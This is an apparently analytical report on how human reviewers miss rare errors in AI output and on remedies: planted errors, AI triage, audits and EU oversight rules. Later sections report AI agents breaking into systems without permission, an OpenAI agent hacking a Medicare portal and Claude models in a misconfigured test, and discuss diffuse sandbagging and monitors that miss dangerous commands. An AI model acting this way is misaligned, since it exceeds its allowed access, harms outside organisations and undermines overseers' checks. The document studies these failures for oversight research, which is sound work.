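In a batch of 200 blasts and 800 healthy cells, the last method would miss about 18 blasts and wrongly flag about 24 healthy cells. A majority vote would miss 56 blasts. People's answers therefore already contained most of the information needed to find the blasts. They had given many of the missed blasts a higher probability than the healthy cells, but the average was still below 50%. They seem to have missed these blasts more because their threshold was too high than because they failed to look.

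Correcting each person separately made the misses worse. Epping and colleagues think such corrections are unstable when each person has seen only a modest number of known images. Someone who made the minimum 200 judgements would have seen about 67 known images, including about 13 blasts. In work where 1% of outputs contain an error, 67 known outputs would typically include one error or none, so an organisation would have to plant extra errors to estimate each reviewer's correction.

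The method is also labour-intensive, requiring nine judgements per item, plus one on a known image for every two on the real work. But a less demanding version might suit AI review. A reviewer could estimate how likely an output is to be wrong, instead of only approving or rejecting it, and the organisation could decide what level of doubt justifies a second look.

### Planted threats at airports

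Airports have planted fake threats in routine baggage screening for many years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual and then learns that the threat was fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require the method. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) says in *Threat Image Projection* that it keeps officers "focused and attentive".

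Airports typically plant threats in about 1% to 4% of X-ray baggage images, according to Buser's *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023). In one of Buser's experiments, 71 professional screeners did two one-hour sessions of simulated screening, one with threats in 12.5% of bags and one with threats in 50%. They detected a larger share of the threats in the 50% session and also raised more false alarms.

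The experimenters had told the screeners how common threats would be, but the screeners' false-alarm rate kept changing during the first 20 minutes, falling when threats were scarce and rising when they were common. People evidently have to experience how often a target appears before they fully adjust to it. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" may therefore do little for a reviewer who hasn't seen a mistake all week.

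Planting errors creates extra reviews and false alarms. The ideal reviewer described earlier has a *d′* of 2, treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and misses nine of the ten errors in 1,000 outputs. Adding 100 faulty outputs would raise the prevalence of errors to 10%, and the reviewer would then miss five or six of the ten real errors. The organisation would catch three or four more real errors, but it would have 100 extra reviews and about 17 extra false alarms to handle. That is worthwhile if a missed error could delete a database, but not if it would only misplace a comma. Planting errors at airport rates would help less, because at a prevalence of 4% the same reviewer would still miss about 72% of errors.

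Neither Buser's experiment nor airports' field data compares planting with no planting, so neither shows how many more real bombs or guns planting helps screeners find. Related evidence comes from experiments that simulated watching several security cameras. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports that people failed to detect threats correctly about 45% of the time when only two occurred in two hours, and that the error rate dropped when threats were more frequent.

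Better evidence supports using planted threats to measure performance. Buser analysed a large data set from a European airport and concluded that planted threats can give a reliable and valid measure of how well screeners find real ones. But acceptable reliability requires about 100 planted threats per screener. If 2% of bags contained a planted threat, a screener would have to see 5,000 bags to encounter that many. Someone who reviews 20 AI-written documents a day would need a year of working days to review 5,000, so for most office work, planted errors could measure a team's performance much sooner than an individual's.

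Reviewers might also learn to recognize signs that an error was planted instead of learning to spot the error itself. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners 600 images from an airport. In roughly one image in six, the threat looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners found badly aligned threats slightly more easily, and the researchers estimate that removing this effect would raise the airport's miss rate for planted threats from 11.7% to 12.8%.

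Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the output of AI agents and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could turn the results into a performance score. The software must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on the output. Removing a picture of a gun is simple, but removing a wrong figure from a shared spreadsheet is harder.

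### Sending attention to selected cases

An organisation can use AI to pick the cases that most need human review, so that people don't have to look equally hard at everything. The largest trial of this idea took place in breast cancer screening, which is high-volume work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who each interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

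In the Swedish trial, called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two forms of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard form, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI. In the other, AI software scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also gave the radiologists support in detecting suspicious findings.

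*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, summarizes the trial's published results. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their screen-reading workload was 44% lower. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, published in January. It counts interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This is the closest screening comes to a count of missed errors, although some of these cancers were too small to see, or did not exist, when the woman was screened.

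| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if it was no more than 20% worse, and it met that criterion. The trial shows that a screening programme can cut radiologists' reading by almost half without a large rise in missed cancers. It doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the difference could be due to chance.

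Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is also an imperfect test of why reviewers miss things. It changed the number of readers and gave them AI support at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from concentrating attention. If radiologists knew an image had scored 10, they may also have looked harder because they expected cancer, which would fit the prevalence effect.

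Sorting works only if the cases scored as routine really are routine. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study of Norwegian screening, compared the version of the software used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. The update thus improved the scoring of cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not of those they had missed. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader.

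An error that gets a reassuring score receives the least review. It is grouped with cases where errors are even rarer than before, and the reviewer has reason to think it is safe. In MASAI, a radiologist still read every image. But when an automated check approves a coding agent's commands, as Anthropic's now does by default for many users, a dangerous command that the check mistakes for a safe one runs without anyone seeing it. Anthropic's classifier caught 89% of planted commands, and the other 11% would run unseen.

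Whether sorting helps overall depends on how bad the review was to begin with. Suppose that routine work contains 100 errors and reviewers miss 80 of them. Sorting lets them look closely at selected outputs, where they miss only 30% of errors, and they catch nothing in the rest. If the score selects a share *s* of the errors, the number missed is

100 × (1 − 0.7*s*)

Sorting then reduces misses when *s* exceeds 29%, so even a poor score is an improvement. If reviewers had been missing only 40 of the 100 errors, the score would have to select at least 86% of the errors. A mediocre score therefore does the most harm in organisations whose reviewers are already doing well.

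### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues describe several versions. A reviewer might have to record their own view before seeing the AI's, or choose whether to see it at all. The system might display the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" or require an explicit check before an agent takes a consequential step.

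Unlike planted threats, these designs are meant to stop a reviewer from drifting towards the answer on the screen, however common errors are. In Dong and colleagues' study, experts scored each teaching video before seeing the AI's scores. They missed many planted errors but mostly kept their own scores. Committing to an answer first may therefore protect the final decision, though the study had no comparison group to confirm this.

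Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that users may like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance. The cost-benefit account of overreliance would predict this, because forcing makes people do work they had decided was not worthwhile. Users' dislike matters when they can switch the safeguard off. Many Claude Code users already skip some of its approval prompts, and also requiring a written reason might lead more of them to do so.

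Forcing also suits hard cases better than routine work. A doctor with one puzzling patient can spend five minutes writing down a diagnosis before consulting the AI, but a clerk who first drafted each of 400 standard letters would lose the benefit of having the AI write them. A lighter design might work better for quick approvals. In Fleck and Mitroff's visual searches, people missed far fewer rare targets when they could reverse their last answer. A coding agent could similarly wait a few seconds before running an approved command, so the user could cancel it. This would help someone who had clicked too fast, but not someone who had never read the command.

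Training people to be critical of AI has less support. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's erroneous advice. The trial lacked the comparison needed to show whether training made them less likely to be misled.

Practice without AI may do more for reviewers who have lost skill. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. The study only compared two periods, so some other change between them may explain the drop. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task unaided, and a trial could test whether this prevents such a decline.

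### Breaks and limits on volume

European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser, who believes the limit comes from laboratory research on vigilance, tested it in a one-hour experiment. Some screeners worked straight through, and others took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. The breaks did not affect how well they detected threats, and neither group got worse over the hour. But the screeners without breaks reported more distress, which could matter over months of work.

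Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month field study at an international airport, where one group could screen for up to 60 minutes at a time. They detected a smaller share of planted threats as a session went on, but only when they were inspecting many images per minute. In an earlier airport study that Buser also describes, with sessions of up to 30 minutes, detection fell by two percentage points as sessions went on, but only at rates above 5.4 images per minute.

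These results are evidence against monotony as the main cause of misses, at least over an hour, and support the version of the rival claim that blames volume. They aren't conclusive, because screeners in the field study could stop early if they felt tired, so the weakest sessions may have ended before performance dropped. But an organisation choosing between more breaks and a slower queue has some reason to slow the queue.

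*Flow-by-Flow* cites research on American-style promotion rules for patent examiners, which give examiners fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

*Flow-by-Flow* itself proposes a cap on the amount of material that enters review. It starts from a simple condition: the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes must not exceed the time reviewers have. If reviewers' total time stays constant and is now *s* times what they need, and the load grows by a fraction *g* each year, they run out of time after

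ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*) years

If the review load grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth. The amount of code that regular contributors submitted to public AI projects grew faster, by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026, or about 59% a year. At that rate, doubling the number of reviewers would offset only a year and a half of growth, assuming each line took as long to review as before. Slowing the growth of the load helps for much longer than a single round of hiring.

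Under the proposed cap, the institution would estimate the work a submission involves from things it can count, such as the pages, claims and references in a patent application. Nobody would have to judge the submission's quality first, because that would use up the time the cap is meant to save. Anyone could exceed the cap after a waiting period tied to their identity. Good submissions would wait along with bad ones, which is a serious drawback for urgent court filings.

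No institution has tested the full scheme. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, it delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone, but most runs lost this advantage if the cap's effect faded within about six years. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv adopted a simpler limit of two submissions per person a month, which limits the load but doesn't show that the remaining papers get better scrutiny. The scheme is designed for institutions that anyone can submit to. A company whose own agents produce the work can have them produce less, though it gives up some of the speed it bought them for.

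### Checking a random sample

An organisation can also leave the volume alone and have people check a small part of it properly. Suppose that 1% of outputs contain an error and a reviewer checks 300 of them, chosen at random, without missing anything. The chance that all 300 are sound is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, so the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

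If the 300 came from a month's 10,000 outputs, the sample would contain about three of the 100 errors, and the other 97 or so would go through. Sampling estimates how often errors occur and can show that something has gone wrong with the system, but it doesn't catch every error. The estimate is also rough, since three errors in 300 outputs is consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

A sample of this size usually misses rare disasters. If one output in 10,000 would delete a live database, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of including one, and finding it after the command has run may be too late. Sampling therefore suits frequent errors that someone can still correct, such as wrong figures in unsent letters.

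The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer misses 60% of errors, as people did in several of the planted-error experiments, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 70%, and the measured error rate will average 0.4% instead of 1%. Checking 300 outputs instead of 10,000 gives a reviewer 33 times as long for each, which should help with overload. But only 1% of the sampled outputs contain errors, so the reviewer still faces the prevalence effect. Adding planted errors to the sample would make real ones less surprising and show how many the reviewer misses.

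### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026 for laboratories where AI writes most of the code. The audits examine people rather than outputs. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the laboratory trains a model, and studies it in depth. The people responsible then get short notice of a meeting, similar to an oral thesis defence, that lasts perhaps 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

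Every important aspect of the design, the code and the process must have at least one person in the room who can explain it thoroughly. The team must also know the results well, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field often doesn't know. If the team fails, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has learned what it was missing. After repeated failures, the team would lose its authority to release anything.

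The audits use the same arithmetic as other random samples, though the failure rate here is the share of projects that nobody adequately understands.

| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

The method can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding with fairly little work, but not a single badly understood project. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would occupy two auditors for three months, taking about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours from the laboratory's staff. This excludes the work of bringing the auditors in and giving them access. The auditors would spend roughly 45 hours on each project.

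Staff might read their work more carefully if they know they may have to explain it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. This sense of accountability is the most plausible way for audits to reduce missed errors in projects that no auditor examines, but that is an inference from a different setting.

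The audits have had no real-world trial, and their designers call the grading rules immature. The proposed pilot would test whether auditors agree with one another and can finish on time. If auditors found few gaps in staff's understanding, the pilot could not show whether staff understood their work or the audits missed the gaps. A team can also pass with a wrong result, because the grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension.

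## Where evaluations and deployment rules direct scrutiny

Planted errors, slower queues and comprehension audits all take money and expert time. Someone who accepts the rival claim might want to divert that money and time from studying rare, dramatic scenarios, such as an AI system that helps build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. The argument for this has three premises: that AI developers and regulators give most of their scrutiny to rare scenarios, that the errors people miss in routine work do more harm in total, and that an extra hour of scrutiny would therefore prevent more harm in routine work.

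### What frontier safety frameworks cover

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under the company's own framework, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings (a model acting against its developers' intentions where it could do great damage), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had a similar list and added harmful manipulation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models names four "systemic" risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

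The frameworks concentrate on rare, dramatic scenarios because developers wrote them to prevent catastrophes, and none of their lists includes the case of a tired reviewer approving a wrong figure.

Evaluations and deployment rules still depend on ordinary review. Anthropic's report lists reviews of proposed code changes among the safeguards that could block a dangerous action inside the company. Where people do those reviews, the safeguard works only if they pay attention, and most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

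### What public benchmarks cover

Developers also report scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The balance there is very different. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the Code of Practice concerns each one tests. The last column of the table gives the six benchmarks equal weight in the average, so the largest doesn't determine most of the result. The shares overlap because a question can test several concerns.

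| What the questions test | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Knowledge of weapons of mass destruction | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, or doing AI research | 0 | 0% |

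Only 844 questions, or 0.4%, concerned loss of control. Even that count overstates the coverage, because 813 of them fell under "misalignment" and were mostly exam questions about ethical theories. Prandi and colleagues complain that public testing neglects the dramatic risks, which is the opposite of the charge that too much scrutiny goes to them.

Their figures need careful interpretation, though. Most of the "hallucination" questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where any wrong answer counts as a hallucination, so they test knowledge more than honesty. The sorting model also classified 1,852 of the 2,500 academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is hard to believe. And the six benchmarks leave out SecureBio, a biological-risk benchmark that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used, according to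 the researchers' own survey. The near-absence of weapons questions is therefore partly a result of which benchmarks they picked.

The number of questions in an evaluation is a poor measure of how much scrutiny a model receives. A single trial of whether a model helps people make a pathogen could take experts months, while a computer can mark thousands of exam answers in an afternoon. A model that crosses a threshold in a safety framework may also have to wait for stronger safeguards before release, whereas a poor score on an exam benchmark only embarrasses its developer.

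Safety benchmarks also mostly test familiar failures. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 tested only known types of risk with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipated, and only two looked for unforeseen behaviour. The review doesn't show how testing divides between routine errors and rare disasters, because a known risk can be either. For example, a standard list of requests for bomb-making instructions tests a known risk.

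Its findings on severity matter more here. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Benchmark results therefore offer little basis for arguing that routine errors do more harm than rare ones, or the reverse, because most benchmarks did not record harm.

Yu and colleagues suggest weighting failures by how often the situation comes up in real use:

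calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

In an example from Yu and colleagues, an older Anthropic model refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so it failed about twice as often on the second kind. Requests of that kind were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations, which made the estimated exposure about six times as high, at roughly 7 in 100,000 requests against 1 in 100,000. The formula is the same as the one for missed errors, except that the model's failures to refuse replace the reviewer's misses. They recommend also multiplying likelihood by severity, which gives the comparison needed in the argument over priorities.

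### How many tests include a reviewer

All six benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP* score a model's answers to questions. None tests whether a person reviewing those answers would notice the wrong ones. Questions about evading human oversight would come closest, but the benchmarks contain none, and such questions would measure how well the model misleads people rather than how well people detect being misled.

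Nobody appears to have counted how many evaluations measure human reviewers. Many organisations rely on human review as a safeguard, but the evidence for it is limited. The four planted-error experiments with a reported miss rate included 1,121 people, 1,053 of them in Anthropic's.

A fair complaint about misallocated scrutiny is that researchers rarely test whether the people responsible for catching ordinary errors do so. Researchers routinely test models for those errors, but a model's accuracy doesn't show how well its overseers catch them. If a model is right 99% of the time, its overseers may be catching most of the remaining errors or hardly any.

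### What incident collections show

Records of real incidents are a rough check on whether tests target the harms that occur. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, coded entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The entries most often involved service robots, language and vision models, and self-driving cars, and the problems included racial discrimination, physical danger and unfair algorithms. The heavy testing for bias reported in *Bench-2-CoP* looks sensible given these incidents, but Wei and Zhou's study predates ChatGPT and most current uses of AI.

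AI developers have found very different incidents by searching their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. To look for more, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts of model activity for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no others of similar severity.

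The four break-ins are far fewer than the 2,184 court decisions on AI-invented material that Damien Charlotin had collected by October. If every incident counts the same, ordinary errors dominate. But a false citation usually leads to a rebuke or a fine, and the two figures come from completely different kinds of search.

Coded collections also lack the information needed to determine where oversight fails. The causal scheme of the MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether they intended it, and whether it happened before or after deployment. It has no code for whether somebody approved the output beforehand, or whether a competent reviewer could have judged it. Adding those two codes would take little work and would let researchers distinguish cases in which a reviewer failed at an easy check from cases in which nobody had the chance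 to review anything.

### The European rules

Human oversight rules apply mostly to frequent decisions. The EU's AI Act classifies uses that can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples that include sorting job applicants' CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. An employer or a bank may make thousands of such decisions a year. A competent person could judge many of them by looking closely, so regulators are concerned with more than rare catastrophes.

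Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot unexpected behaviour, override an output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

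These requirements are sensible, but they mostly concern what overseers are able to do. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. Knowing about automation bias probably does little to correct it, judging by how slowly airport screeners adjusted to threat rates they already knew.

One provision goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Because either person can stop a false match, the second check adds protection, whereas a majority vote might not.

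The oversight duty is not yet in force for most of these uses. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU postponed the deadline for Annex III uses by 16 months but did not change their obligations, including human oversight.

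The chapter on general-purpose models, which covers systemic risks, has applied since August 2025. Europe will therefore have had rules on rare, severe risks for more than two years before the duty to oversee routine high-risk decisions applies. This gap is better evidence of misplaced priorities than the content of the rules, but it seems to result more from delays in writing technical standards than from a judgement about which risks matter. European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the standards that companies would use to comply, and by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The standard covering human oversight is still in development, so its drafters could still ask companies to measure how many errors their overseers miss.

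The Act also has an exemption for simple work. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the Annex III areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. It can qualify if it

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents or finding duplicate applications;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a letter;
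- detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

A system that profiles people never qualifies. Otherwise, the company that supplies the system makes the assessment itself and must document it.

If oversight fails most in routine work, this exemption is misdirected, because it lifts the oversight duty from some of the most routine tasks. Suppose that software in a benefits office files a claimant's medical certificate in the wrong folder. Omissions like this are hard to notice, so even a careful, well-trained official may decide the claim without learning that the certificate exists.

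On the other hand, a duty to watch every spelling correction and duplicate check would greatly increase reviewers' workload, and high volume is one of the best-supported reasons that they miss errors. The exemption's weak point is its test of material influence, because the supplier may not know how often files go missing or whether anyone notices, and both affect whether filing influences a decision.

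European data-protection law restricts decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that a company bases solely on automated processing. Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection regulators adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid the restriction by adding someone who merely signs off. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, would have failed this test. A reviewer with full authority who opens every file but reads inattentively would probably still pass.

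### Whether rare errors do more of the harm

The case for studying rare scenarios is based on total harm, not the rate or number of missed errors. A few irreversible events could do more harm than many small mistakes that someone later corrects.

In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters very much, so that we care only about a system's average behaviour over a period long enough to collect new data and retrain it. If an AI system drafts bad letters for a week, its developers can retrain it on better ones, and the harm is bearable. Retraining afterwards is not enough if one bad decision can do lasting damage before anyone can react. This distinction explains why many safety researchers worry less about routine errors, though Christiano used it to divide up a research problem, not to argue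 where human reviewers should spend their time.

Anthropic's risk report similarly separates reversible threats from irreversible ones, and argues separately for each that the company's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe.

A recent break-in shows that the rare scenarios are no longer hypothetical. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026),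 OpenAI apologises for the breach and describes it as a new kind of cyber incident.

Tests of cyber capabilities are supposed to anticipate events like an agent breaking into a government system on its own initiative. The damage this time was slight, but the next portal an agent breaks into might hold patient records. Improving how officials check letters would not have helped.

The breach was extraordinary, but it went unnoticed for reasons common in high-volume work. The task was ordinary, and nobody could have read billions of training and evaluation runs as they happened. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident only by 12 August, after going back over those runs. The company told the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for tips from the public. An urgent warning is easy to miss in a busy inbox, and staff noticed the email almost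 36 hours later, in a daily sweep.

Outside reviewers have also questioned how well developers can rule out rare disasters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

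This is a strong reason not to cut back on rare scenarios. If the risk is low because models have limited capability, it will rise as they improve unless something else keeps it low. The review itself was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though the company removed nothing.

A later assessment of automated AI research had much more access to Anthropic's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Only people who study rare risks closely are likely to find this kind of error in judging a threshold.

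Jurkovic and colleagues also reported that examples in the unpublished version of the risk report made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Although the purpose of monitoring is to prevent a catastrophe, it is high-volume work because it means checking enormous numbers of mostly harmless actions for a few bad ones.

### Small errors that nobody corrects

The argument that people can fix small errors later depends on someone noticing them. If an AI system puts a wrong figure in 100 letters a week and each error costs the recipient $20, the total harm is $8,000 if the organisation finds the fault after four weeks and $104,000 if it takes a year. A reviewer looking at a single letter would see the same trivial mistake in both cases. Christiano's condition therefore concerns how fast people detect and repair errors as well as how bad each one is, so routine work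 meets it only if somebody is checking.

Even developers that search hard can be slow to find incidents. One of Anthropic's four break-ins happened in January 2026. The company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the set that contained it. Staff came across that set only in August, while gathering material for METR.

Another reply is that small harms may build up into a large one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions from AI gradually weaken a society's institutions until the society collapses after a shock it could once have absorbed. If Kasirzadeh is right, ranking incidents one at a time will miss part of the danger.

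Kasirzadeh's mechanism, though, applies only to harms that make one another worse, as when false information weakens the institutions that would have corrected other falsehoods. Invented court citations might qualify if judges began to rely on decisions that cited them. Most clerical errors, such as wrong meeting times, don't compound in this way, so adding up the individual harms gives a fair estimate of the total.

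Safety testing links the two kinds of failure more directly. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. It is easy to check whether a test environment can reach the internet. This ordinary setup error turned a test for a dangerous capability into a series of real break-ins. It also meant that any conclusions about how the model behaves in a sealed simulation came from an environment with internet access.

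Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that undetected errors could lead to a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment if AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. They argue that this could happen even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. In most fields, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but there may be no later experiment here because the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system.

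In one of their examples, the mistake is mundane. An agent writing a test for scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden aim) might put "scheming" in the test file's name, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it, though anyone who did would see the problem at once.

Most of the paper, however, is about harder problems, where there are no clear criteria and human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much a laboratory result reveals about a more powerful system. Bowkis and colleagues say many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify. Their argument therefore supports more scrutiny of hard cases at least as much as of routine ones.

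Their point about correlated evidence applies to both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs three tests on a dangerous model and each has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing it. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance that all three clear the model is 0.1%. If the errors all come from a fault in code the tests share, the chance is 10%, whether the fault is a deep conceptual mistake or a misplaced minus sign. A reviewer who approves that code without reading it, because it seems routine, can let through an error that makes all three tests clear a dangerous model.

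A misaligned model could also deliberately do damage through routine work. Anthropic's risk report considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does many pieces of work slightly worse than it could. No single output would need to look alarming. Catching this would depend on the people and automated monitors that check everyday research code. A company that moved all its scrutiny to dramatic scenarios could therefore miss one of the scenarios it was most worried about.

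### Where an extra hour would do more good

Even if routine errors do more harm in total, reviewing more routine work might not be the best use of an extra hour. What matters is how much harm that hour would prevent:

harm prevented = outputs reviewed × prevalence × rise in the catch rate × harm per error

Suppose that in one extra hour, a reviewer could look properly at 60 routine outputs or 2 hard ones. The figures below are invented.

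| | Outputs | Prevalence | Errors present | Rise in catch rate | Extra errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work | 60 | 1% | 0.6 | 40 points | 0.24 |
| Hard cases | 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 20 points | 0.12 |

Both batches contain the same number of errors, on average. A reviewer who spends the hour on routine work catches twice as many of them, because a closer look helps more when the reviewer can recognise the problem. Spending the hour on hard work is better only if the errors there do more than twice as much harm.

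That break-even point moves a long way with modest changes to the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes only what it describes.

| Assumption | How many times as harmful hard errors must be |
|---|---|
| As above | More than 2 |
| Only 0.2% of routine outputs contain an error | More than 0.4 |
| A closer look raises the routine catch rate by only 10 points | More than 0.5 |
| An extra hour raises the catch rate on hard cases by only 5 points | More than 8 |
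| Others would fix 80% of missed routine errors and 20% of missed hard ones before they did any harm | More than 0.5 |

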